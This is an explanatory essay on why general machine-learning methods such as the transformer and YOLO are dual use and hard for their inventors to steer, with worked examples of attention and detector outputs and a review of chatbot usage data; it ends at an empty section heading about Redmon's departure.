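# General machine-learning methods: why they serve many uses and why their developers can hardly steer the effects

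## What a general method is and what dual use means

A machine-learning method is a reusable technique for building computer models that learn from data. It may be an architecture (the layout of a neural network), a training objective (the numerical score that training tries to improve), an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers to improve that score) or a fine-tuning recipe (a procedure for further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset). A method is general if it works on many kinds of data and many problems. The best-known example is the transformer, the architecture of most leading AI models today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, credits it with progress in translation, image recognition and speech recognition.

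Researchers usually publish their methods, so anyone with data and computing power can use them. People often use them for purposes the inventors never considered, and some of those uses cause harm. Long before computer scientists did, chemists and nuclear physicists faced the question of whether the people who develop a method can influence who benefits from it and who is harmed. In machine learning, this question is easy to confuse from the start because "the technology" can mean at least four different things.

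### Method, model, application, effect

A research team publishes a method. Someone applies it to particular data with particular computing power to produce a model. Someone, perhaps a third party, then uses the model for a purpose in some setting, which is an application. The application affects people when, for example, it helps a doctor catch a cancer early or leads the police to stop the wrong person. Different people usually make the decisions at each layer, and a decision at one layer may do little to constrain the next.

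The inventors of a method choose its mathematical form, the problems on which they demonstrate it, and whether to release their code. They often don't choose a use for it. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, says in the checklist authors fill in with their papers that it expects many submissions to be foundational work with no particular application in view. The difficulty is that such work can still have consequences for society, as NeurIPS also notes in the checklist.

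A purpose normally first enters at the model layer, where someone picks the data and decides what the model should predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations can do it. But adapting an existing model can take far less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. The model layer therefore often has two sets of decision-makers, a rich company that trains the base model and a much larger group that alters it. The second group doesn't need the company's permission if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and change them.

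The line between a model and what people build around it is hard to draw. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model". For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of an architecture and trained parameters, while a system consists of the model and other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. An application is a system used by a particular user for a particular purpose, and one system can have thousands of applications.

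Who is held responsible for harm can depend on these distinctions. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the makers of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to build it, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may well have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, a US company that trained a face-recognition system on up to three billion images, argued in its defence that its algorithm was a neutral component, distinct from the database of faces. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the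 European Union, Canada or Australia, although differences in privacy law explain more of that outcome than its argument does. As the paper describes them, none of the three disputes involved the inventors of the underlying methods.

Nobody fully controls how a method's predictions affect people. A correct prediction may not help a patient if the hospital has no bed, and the harm a wrong one does to a suspect depends on what the police do next. Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the Université de Montréal, argues in the short essay *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that no single actor can oversee how people use knowledge or technology once it has moved to a new context. Researchers shape which risks are foreseeable, funders shape what researchers work on, and governments regulate particular uses, often after a technology has begun to spread. The essay gives the example of contact-tracing tools, which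 developers built for public health during the COVID-19 pandemic but which also raised worries about lasting surveillance and other uses of the data.

### The same arithmetic for tumours and for pedestrians

A calculation small enough to do by hand shows why the inventor of a method has so little hold on its use. Take three pairs of numbers: inputs x of 1, 2 and 3, with measured answers y of 2, 4 and 6. The model has one parameter, w, and predicts each answer as w times x. The training objective is half the sum of the squared errors:

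L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] = 7(w − 2)²

A lower L is better. Gradient descent computes the slope of L at the current w and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. Far larger versions of this method train nearly all neural networks. Here the slope is 14w − 28. We start from w = 0 and make each step 0.05 times the slope.

At w = 0 the slope is −28, so the first step takes w to 0 + 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, and the error score L falls from 28 to 2.52. At w = 1.4 the slope is −8.4, so the second step adds 0.42, bringing w to 1.82 and the score to about 0.23. More steps would move w closer to 2, which fits the data exactly. After two steps, the model predicts 1.82 × 2.5 = 4.55 for a new input of 2.5.

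So far the numbers have had no meaning. Here are two that they could have.

| Number | In a hospital | On a street camera |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, 2, 3 | Width of a shadow on a scan, in tens of pixels | Distance a pedestrian's outline moves between two frames, in tens of pixels |
| y = 2, 4, 6 | Diameter of the tumour, in centimetres | Walking speed, in kilometres per hour |
| w = 1.82 | Centimetres of tumour per ten pixels | Kilometres per hour per ten pixels |
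| Prediction of 4.55 | A tumour 4.55 cm across | A person walking at 4.55 km/h |

No line of the calculation changes between the columns. Somebody who inspected only the code could not tell the hospital from the camera.

Improvements to the method also carry over to both uses. Suppose a researcher notices that a step of 1/14 times the slope, instead of 0.05, would take w from 0 to exactly 2 in a single move. The hospital and the camera operator would save the same number of steps. The researcher cannot withhold the improvement from one of them without keeping it secret from everybody. The two columns differ in ways the researcher does not control: where the numbers came from, whether the people they describe consented, and what somebody does after reading "4.55".

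Real methods are slightly less general than this one. An architecture suited to images helps people with image data more than people with tabular data, and researchers choose which problems to solve first, so a method treats two uses equally only if their data look alike. People also dispute whether research on such methods is morally neutral, and the arithmetic cannot settle that question.

### Two meanings of dual use

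A technology with both good and bad applications is usually called "dual use", but the term has two different meanings. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Trade law still reflects that origin. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, applies the term to items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The broader meaning covers anything made for a decent purpose that also has a harmful one.

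Military uses can be beneficial and civilian uses can be harmful. Software that finds landmines for an army is military and mostly beneficial, while software that picks out peaceful protesters for a police force is civilian and can harm the protesters. The EU's regulation itself goes beyond the civil–military meaning of dual use, since exporters also need authorisation for cybersurveillance items likely to serve internal repression.

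Capabilities and categories can cross these lines, as finished products do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in disaster response, treats dual use as a movement of capabilities between settings. For example, a system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance. The meaning of a category such as "vulnerability assessment" changes when it moves from relief workers assessing people in a disaster to an army assessing enemy targets. A general method is about as easy to move as a capability can be, because it doesn't bring the data or labels from its last setting.

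Philosophers disagree about what makes something dual use. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) separates three views. Dual use may be a property of the object, as with nuclear material. It may come from the user's intention, in which case almost anything qualifies. Or it may depend on the social context in which people exchange and use the thing. Hähnel prefers the third view but includes elements of the other two. His example fits the arithmetic above: one pattern-recognition algorithm could select military targets or, suitably adapted, identify cancer cells. The first view helps least with a general method, because a slope and a step size have no dangerous property to find. This matters in practice because lists of controlled goods rest on that view. Hähnel objects that such lists are never complete and that, if mere potential for risk were enough, they would have to include knives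 and computers.

In its broad meaning, dual use covers anything that could do harm as well as good. That includes ordinary kitchen tools such as knives, yet nobody holds a knife maker responsible for a stabbing. The two main ways to narrow the definition are by intention and by the size of the harm.

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, take the first approach. For natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, they define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. They arrived at this definition through a survey, in which 56% of respondents agreed with a looser draft about tasks that people can intentionally turn to a harmful secondary purpose. But most found the draft too vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" or as "harmful".

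The revised definition is more precise, but Kaffee and colleagues deliberately exclude two things from it. The first is unintended secondary harm, such as machine translation that treats the sexes differently because of bias in its training data. The second is work whose primary use they consider already harmful, such as predicting reoffending. They also define "harm" as violence as opposed to sanction, which is roughly violence that those in power regard as justified. Read strictly, this could exclude a government's lawful surveillance programme, although the paper's checklist includes a question about whether companies or governments could use the research for surveillance.

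An older definition, by Hovy and Spruit in 2016, describes dual use as unintended consequences of research. Kaffee and colleagues say that this leaves out malicious reuse, but *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on another survey in the field, calls it the broader of the two definitions and adopts it for that reason. The disagreement is about whose intentions count. A fraudster intends the fraud, but the researcher whose software wrote the fraudster's letters did not, so from the researcher's side malicious reuse is an unintended consequence. That reading seems the more natural one, and under it the older definition covers both accidents and abuse.

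Biosecurity policy narrows the term by scale. It uses the phrase "dual use research of concern", which became prominent after experiments such as the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, published in 2005. Applied to AI, the test is whether a technology has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. This excludes the knife but, unlike the malice test, includes harm caused by carelessness. The test misses harm that comes in small amounts. A faked nude image of one schoolgirl is a disaster for her, but it doesn't meet a test designed with pandemics in mind unless somebody adds up all the cases. Slow effects are also missed, since risk assessments of this type rarely extend beyond the medium term.

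Definitions of dual use that require harmful intent or a possible catastrophe miss some harms. For example, a warehouse manager might buy the model that estimates walking speed to see which employees dawdle. The manager intends good management and no catastrophe is likely, yet the employees may be a good deal worse off. Williams-Jones describes the general case, in which technology for workplace efficiency becomes a means of controlling staff, and objects to tests of intent because they miss it. For general methods, it is therefore safer to define dual use broadly, as the capacity to serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whether or not anybody means harm. But practically every general method fits this definition, so the label alone settles very little.

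In the survey behind *Thorny Roses*, researchers rated how vulnerable the tasks in their own area were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.3 for applications of language processing and 3.2 for machine-learning methods for language processing. This may mean that researchers see the danger less clearly the further they are from an application, but only 48 people completed the questionnaire and some areas had as few as three answers, so the gap may be noise. Nearly a third of respondents (31.8%) took no steps against misuse. The most common step among the rest, at 22.7%, was to pick tasks that seemed hard to abuse, such as niche ones that would not generalise. Developers of general methods cannot take this step, because they want their work to generalise.

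### What would count as steering

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. A dual-use technology need not be general-purpose. Nerve gas precursors, for example, have civil and military uses but have not transformed the economy. When a technology is both dual-use and general-purpose, every general improvement also improves its harmful uses, as in the camera calculation above.

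Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same work if its author had abstained. If a rival group would have published the same architecture six months later, a researcher who declines to publish delays it by six months and gives up whatever influence comes with being first. If nobody else was close, abstaining could matter a great deal. The researcher has to estimate replaceability at the time and can never check the estimate, because only one of the two outcomes happens.

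David Collingridge set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread over many hands, so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them quickly. A published method fits this advice badly in one way, because an author who releases a revised version cannot recall the earlier one from the people who already have it.

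None of this makes steering impossible by definition. Steering means acting to direct a method's benefits or harms to chosen uses or groups. It succeeds if a developer's choice measurably changes which uses gain or who suffers harm. The developer may be the inventor of the method or someone who trains a model with it. Good intentions do not count as success, and neither does an ethics statement that changes nobody's behaviour.

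Suppose that a method released without conditions would end up in 60 hospital projects and 40 surveillance projects. Its developer attaches a restrictive licence, and the numbers fall to 30 and 20. That may be worth doing, but it doesn't steer the method's use, because the proportions stay the same. If the numbers had fallen to 55 and 15, the developer would have steered its use towards hospitals. A developer can also steer by helping one side instead of hindering the other. For example, publishing a large, well-labelled set of tumour scans might raise the hospital projects from 60 to 90 and leave surveillance at 40.

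Even the figures 55 and 15 could be misleading. If the 25 missing surveillance projects switched to a competing method, the people in front of the cameras are no better off, and the developer has improved only the method's record. A fair test would track the uses and the people affected, and compare them with what would have happened otherwise. Such evidence is rare, and nobody keeps a register of what downstream users (the people who take up a published method or a released model and decide what it is for) do with it. Researchers mostly rely on downloads, citations and patents, which show that somebody picked the method up but reveal much less about whom it helped or hurt.

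## The Transformer: from machine translation to many fields

The transformer is easier to trace than most methods because people who reuse it nearly always cite the same paper. Eight researchers at Google wrote that paper, which was about machine translation.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to remove a bottleneck in machine translation. The best translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. The computation for word 20 cannot start until the one for word 19 has finished, which leaves most of the capacity of graphics chips unused, since they can perform thousands of multiplications at once. Several other groups were working on the same bottleneck with convolutional networks, which handle all the words in parallel but need more steps to connect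 distant words. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already published a recurrent translation system in 2014 that used attention, a calculation that connects any two words directly. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. Given how many people were working on the problem, somebody else might well have reached a similar design within a few years.

Their larger model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far a machine translation overlaps with human ones. The best earlier result, from several models combined, was 26.4. Training took three and a half days on eight chips, and the researchers estimated that it used less than a third of the computation behind the earlier record. A smaller version, trained in 12 hours, scored 27.3, which also beat every earlier system. The French result is less clear. The abstract and the results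 table give 41.8, but the running text gives 41.0, and only the higher figure would beat the 41.3 scored by the best earlier combination of models. The smaller version did worse in French than all the listed competitors. The gain in quality was therefore real but modest, and the saving in training time was arguably more important.

The team tested their model on one task besides translation, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With about 40,000 training sentences and hardly any tuning, it scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best system trained on the same data. In their conclusion, they said they planned to extend the method to images, audio and video. The method was later extended to all three, but the paper does not discuss what people might use it for in those media.

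### How attention works

A transformer's input has to be split into tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. The English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has its own list of numbers, 512 in the standard model, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. The network replaces each token with its list and from then on works only with lists of numbers.

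Attention mixes the lists, so that the numbers for each token reflect the tokens around it. In the phrase "the river bank", for example, the neighbouring word "river" shows which kind of bank is meant. A translator into German needs this information because the side of a river is *Ufer* and the place that holds money is *Bank*.

For every token, the network multiplies the token's list by three learned grids of numbers. This produces three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the second token affects the first. The value is what the second token contributes. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole calculation as

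Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The table below shows the calculation for the row for "bank", whose query is (1, 1). The numbers are invented, and each list has two entries instead of the real model's 64.

| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
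|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.088 | (0, 1) |
| river | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.734 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.178 | (2, 2) |

1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up. For "river" this gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.
2. Divide each result by √d_k, which is √2 or about 1.41.
3. Apply softmax: raise e (about 2.718) to each score, then divide by the total, 11.37. The results are positive weights that sum to 1.
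4. Multiply each value by its weight and add up: 0.088 × (0, 1) + 0.734 × (4, 0) + 0.178 × (2, 2) = (3.29, 0.44).

The value of "bank" by itself was (2, 2). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, (3.29, 0.44) would represent a bank beside a river. The numbers in a real network have no such labels, but the arithmetic is the same.

The division in step 2 matters when the lists are long. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, their product has a variance of d_k, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8. Softmax applied to scores of 0 and 8 gives the second token more than 99.9% of the weight. A small change in the scores then has almost no effect on the weights, so training gets very little information about how to adjust them. After division by √64, the scores are 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, which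 respond more to small changes in the scores.

The network repeats the calculation for "the" and "river" with their own queries. None of the three calculations depends on another, so a chip can run them all at once, as the Google team wanted. The standard model runs eight such calculations in parallel, each with different learned grids. A version with only one calculation of the same total size scored 0.9 points lower on translation into German. Each token's list then passes through a small ordinary network, which completes one layer. The model stacks six of these layers to process the source sentence and six slightly more complex ones to write the translation.

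Nothing in the formula depends on word order. Shuffle the phrase into "bank river the" and the result for "bank" is still (3.29, 0.44). For a translation method this would be fatal, so the researchers add a second list of numbers to each token's list to mark its position. They tried a fixed pattern of waves and a version that the network learns for itself, and the two did about equally well. As a result, the fact that a sentence runs in one direction enters the model almost entirely through the numbers added at the start. (When the model writes, a mask also hides the words still to come.)

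### What has to change for a picture, a protein or a robot

In the table above, words appear only in the left-hand column. To use the same network on another kind of data, an engineer needs a rule that turns pieces of the data into lists of numbers of the right length and marks their positions. The pieces can be small squares of a picture or the amino acids in a protein. Amino acids come in 20 standard kinds, so the vocabulary shrinks from 37,000 to about 20. A robot's movements can be cut into small steps, with one token for each. A matching rule turns the network's final numbers into a word, a label or a movement.

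That is the principle. Four well-known papers show how closely practice has followed it.

**Language models, June 2018.** Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They kept only the half of the transformer that generates text, without the half that processes the source sentence. The conversion into tokens hardly changed, since the data were still text, but the training objective did. Instead of translating, the model learned to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books, and the team then fine-tuned it for one task at a time. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. This was the first GPT, and the T stands for transformer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the models behind ChatGPT as next-word predictors that typically use the transformer architecture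 and that OpenAI trains further, partly on human preferences, to give good answers.

In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had co-written the original transformer paper. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turned each square into a list of numbers with a single learned matrix multiplication, and fed the lists to a nearly standard transformer. The squares are necessary because attention compares every token with every other. If each pixel were a token, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs. With squares as tokens, it has 196 tokens and 38,416 pairs.

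Because the model was so general, it needed more training data to match convolutional networks, which have the importance of neighbouring pixels built in. When trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, a public collection, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It overtook them after training on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection. Anybody could read the method, but at first few had enough data to get the best results from it.

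In July 2021, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, a sister company of Google, published *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Their system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best entry. Jumper's team changed much more than the transformer's input. They kept the queries, keys, values and softmax, but ran attention both along and down a table of related proteins, added a second grid of numbers for pairs of amino acids, and built a new component that positions the atoms in space. A 2021 paper by Alexander Rives and colleagues, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, fits the principle more closely. They trained a standard transformer on 250 million protein sequences as if they were text,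 and found information about the proteins' shapes in its internal numbers. AlphaFold was far more accurate, so the redesign helped in this field.

*RT-2*, published by Google DeepMind in July 2023, took transformers already trained on pictures and text from the web and fine-tuned them to control a robot arm. Each action consists of eight numbers, which cover the change in the arm's position and rotation, the gripper, and whether to stop. The researchers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and wrote each action as a short string of tokens. In one version, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the text vocabulary to robot movements. The architecture did not change. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

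The claim that only the conversion into tokens changes is therefore almost exactly true of RT-2, true of the image model except for the amount of data it needs, and false of AlphaFold. None of these teams needed permission or help from the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper, although three of the four teams worked for Google or its sister company.

### Why the inventor neither keeps the gains nor directs the adopters

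Economists described this pattern long before the transformer existed. *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives the standard account, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. The definition of a general-purpose technology given earlier is theirs, and they call its third trait, further inventions among adopters, "innovational complementarities". Improving the general technology makes the adopters' own research more profitable, and the adopters' inventions make it more profitable to improve the general technology.

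Complementarity causes a coordination problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose three companies could each build a product on the same method. With the current method, each product would cost 3 to develop and earn 2, so no company starts. Improving the method would cost 4 and raise each product's earnings to 5. Each company would then gain 2, and their total gain of 6 would exceed the cost of the improvement, leaving society better off.

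If the method's developer can collect only a third of the gains, it receives 2 and has no reason to spend 4. If it collects everything, the three companies have no reason to build the products. At 70% it receives 4.2 and covers its cost, but only if all three companies take part, because two would bring in just 2.8. Each decision depends on the others, yet the companies may be in different industries and may never have heard of one another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that innovation will tend to come "too little, too late" when the inventor and the adopters deal with each other at arm's length. A large early customer can ease the problem, as the US military and space programmes did for semiconductors.

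A contract that let an inventor collect a share from each adopter could also set conditions on use. An inventor who publishes openly gives up both the share and this means of steering use. Nothing in the theory implies that complementarity is weaker for harmful products than for good ones.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much innovators keep of the gains they create, using data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the social gains from technological advance, and that most went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the estimate as 2.2% of the total surplus. Innovators start with about 7%, but their share shrinks over time. For comparison, Nordhaus calculated that the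 rise of roughly $6 trillion in the stock-market value of "new economy" firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those firms could keep about 90% of the gains they created.

The transformer easily fits the three traits. It works across many sectors. It also keeps improving in ways that every user can share. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which computes the same attention formula while moving data in memory far less, and this helps protein laboratories and chatbot companies alike. The transformer has also plainly prompted further inventions, including AlphaFold.

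The prediction of "too little, too late" fits less well. Chatterji and colleagues call the speed at which ChatGPT spread unprecedented. One reason may be that Google charged nothing for the method and published its code, so adopters could start without paying. Another may be that many early adopters worked in the same company as the inventors and didn't have to deal at arm's length. Innovation may also have been too slow where it would have done the most good, and the overall speed may hide this, but nobody can observe the ideal rate to compare.

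Data from 2024 allow a rough check of Nordhaus's figure. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave US consumers at least $97 billion of value that year beyond what they paid. If innovators kept 2.2% of the total surplus, their profit would have been about $2.2 billion. OpenAI, the biggest seller of chatbots, reportedly lost around $5 billion that year, so in the short run even 2.2% looks too high for a company in its position. But Nvidia, which makes the chips, earned about $73 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. That is worldwide profit from several lines of business, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure for US consumers. Still, it suggests that producers as a group may keep much more of the gains from AI than Nordhaus's average, with most of their share going to the owner of a scarce input rather than the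 inventor of the method.

Google obtained a US patent on the architecture in 2019 but isn't known to have sued anybody over it. Google has surely earned money by using transformers in its own products, but that is different from being paid for other people's use. All eight authors eventually left Google, and seven founded companies, some of which investors valued at billions of dollars. They did well from their reputation and skill, but this gave them no say over what others did with the method.

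### Who uses transformers now, and for what

The best counts of present use come from the companies that run the largest chatbots. They cover applications built on models that in turn use the Transformer, but they show how far use has spread. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending it 18 billion messages a week. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users.

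The users have become more varied too. Among active users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and that within six months of signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

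People ask ChatGPT for many kinds of help, but a few kinds make up most of the messages. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's figures, reported that in September 2026, 28.1% of messages sought practical guidance such as tutoring or how-to advice, 21.4% concerned writing and 20.2% sought information. Writing had made up 34.1% in July 2024. Only about a third of messages were about work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. In the average country, the ten most common activities accounted for 51.1% of work messages in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% at the start of 2025.

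Individuals' use of Claude has similarly become less concentrated. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, reported that the ten most common tasks on its website made up 19% of traffic in February, down from 24% in November. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, noted that use became more concentrated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, with the top ten tasks at 33%. Use is also uneven across countries. Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 heaviest-using countries accounted for 48% of use per head, up from 45%.

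Two chatbots built on the same architecture can also have quite different uses. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and they compare this with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two figures have different bases, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to different kinds of users, but the gap is large and the architecture can't explain it. The companies' choices about products, prices and customers probably explain a good part of it, which suggests that any steering is done by the people who build applications.

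Anthropic (2026) lists translation as one of more than 30 kinds of output in its June report on Claude. It is less common than explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Of the conversations that produce a translation, 42% are for work and 44% are personal.

### What the usage figures leave out

Those last two percentages point to the main weakness of such data. A classifier can label a message as translation without showing whether the text is a love letter or a threat. Anthropic says of its own categories that knowing what an output is does not reveal what it is for. A fraudster's email and a charity's appeal would both count as email drafts. Anthropic also separates work from personal use and coursework, which helps economists but reveals little about harm.

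Percentages also make rare uses easy to miss. If one message in 10,000 served some seriously harmful purpose, that would be 1.8 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week, but it would round to zero in a table that reports shares to a tenth of a percent.

Some of the people most likely to cause harm are missing from the samples by design. Chatterji and colleagues had good reasons, including privacy, to leave out banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, a group that many people worry about. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

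Even the figures for the neutral categories are uncertain. OpenAI's 2025 study put information-seeking at 24% of use by the middle of that year. The later series uses the same classifier instructions but puts the share for June 2025 at 18.3%, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. The gap may come from differences in how the two draw and average their samples. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States and found that health was the largest of 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten. OpenAI's broad headings don't show this, since a question about a rash might count as guidance or as information.

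Benefits are nearly as hard to see as harms. A log records that somebody asked about a rash, and perhaps that the person seemed satisfied, but not whether the advice was right or what would have happened without it. To learn more, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Of these, 86% said they worked faster and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over whole tasks reported learning as much as everyone else. But these are self-assessments by regular users, only 12% of them women, and Anthropic says the data don't rule out a loss of skill. The survey also could not reach people who never use a chatbot themselves but whose employer, landlord or government uses one on them.

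All these counts cover only what passes through a company's own service, so they exclude open-weight models that people download and run at home. They also exclude transformers that aren't used for chat. The tumour scanner and the street camera in the earlier example could both use a vision transformer, for instance, and neither would be counted.

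## YOLO: an inventor leaves and the method continues

A street camera that measures walking speed must first find the pedestrians in each frame. This task is an example of object detection, in which a program lists the objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. YOLO, short for "you only look once", is among the most widely used methods. Its main inventor, Joseph Redmon, stopped working on computer vision because of military uses and threats to privacy. Other people went on developing the method, so his case shows fairly clearly how much one inventor's refusal can change.

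### One pass over the image

Most object detectors before YOLO reused image classifiers, which can name what a picture shows but not where it is. A leading system, R-CNN, picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object and ran a classifier on each, which took more than 40 seconds per picture. In *You Only Look Once* (2015, presented at a conference in 2016), Redmon, Divvala and colleagues replaced these steps with a single neural network that processes the whole picture once and outputs the boxes around objects and their labels together.

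The system resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and lays a grid of 7 by 7 cells over it. If the centre of a horse falls in a cell, that cell has to detect the horse. For each cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes with five numbers each: two for the position of the box's centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The confidence should be 0 if the box is empty. Otherwise it should equal the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The network also outputs, once per cell, a probability for each kind of object on its list. The team used the 20 kinds in Pascal VOC, a public collection of labelled pictures. The size of the output is therefore

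7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers,

which describe 98 boxes. To score a box, the program multiplies its confidence by the cell's probability for an object. Suppose a cell's two boxes have confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, and its probability for "horse" is 0.9. The scores are 0.72 and 0.09, and a threshold of 0.25 keeps the first box and drops the second. A final step removes near-duplicate boxes around the same object.

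During training, the program compares these numbers with boxes that people drew by hand and adds up the squared errors. Most cells in a typical picture contain no object, and their errors could outweigh the rest, so the researchers multiplied errors in a box's position and size by 5 and errors in the confidence of empty boxes by 0.5.

YOLO's main gain was speed: it processed 45 pictures a second on a graphics card of the time. It scored 63.4 out of 100 on mean average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. Faster R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN, scored 73.2 but processed only 7 pictures a second, and the best earlier detector fast enough for live video scored 26.1. YOLO had trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell predicts only two boxes. The team expected fast detectors to help with driverless cars, devices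 that describe a scene to their users, and robots. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work.

### What a new list of objects changes

With C kinds of object instead of 20, the output has 7 × 7 × (10 + C) numbers.

| List of objects | C | Numbers per cell | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras only | 1 | 11 | 539 |
| Pascal VOC | 20 | 30 | 1,470 |
| COCO, a larger public collection | 80 | 90 | 4,410 |

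Only the last layer of the network has to change size, so training can start from the numbers the other layers have already learned.

Redmon's project page, *YOLO*, explains how to do this for the third version of the method. To move from the COCO list to the Pascal list, a user edits a short settings file to give the number of classes, the location of the pictures and a file of names, then picks the matching description of the network and starts training. In the label files, each object is a line of five numbers, one for its kind and four for its box. A person is number 14, and the word "person" appears only in the file of names, which the program uses to display results.

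The third version has three output layers for objects of different sizes, each with 3 × (5 + C) numbers per cell. The same formula appears in *Activity Monitoring of Islamic Prayer (Salat) Postures using Deep Learning* (2019), which applied the detector to the positions of Muslim prayer, a use that few people who build detectors for driverless cars would have thought of.

Most of the work in adapting YOLO to a new use is labelling images. In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Computer Vision* (2021), Redmon wrote that adding one category means labelling hundreds or thousands of images and retraining the network. This is tedious but doesn't require understanding how the network works.

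### Redmon's doubts and departure

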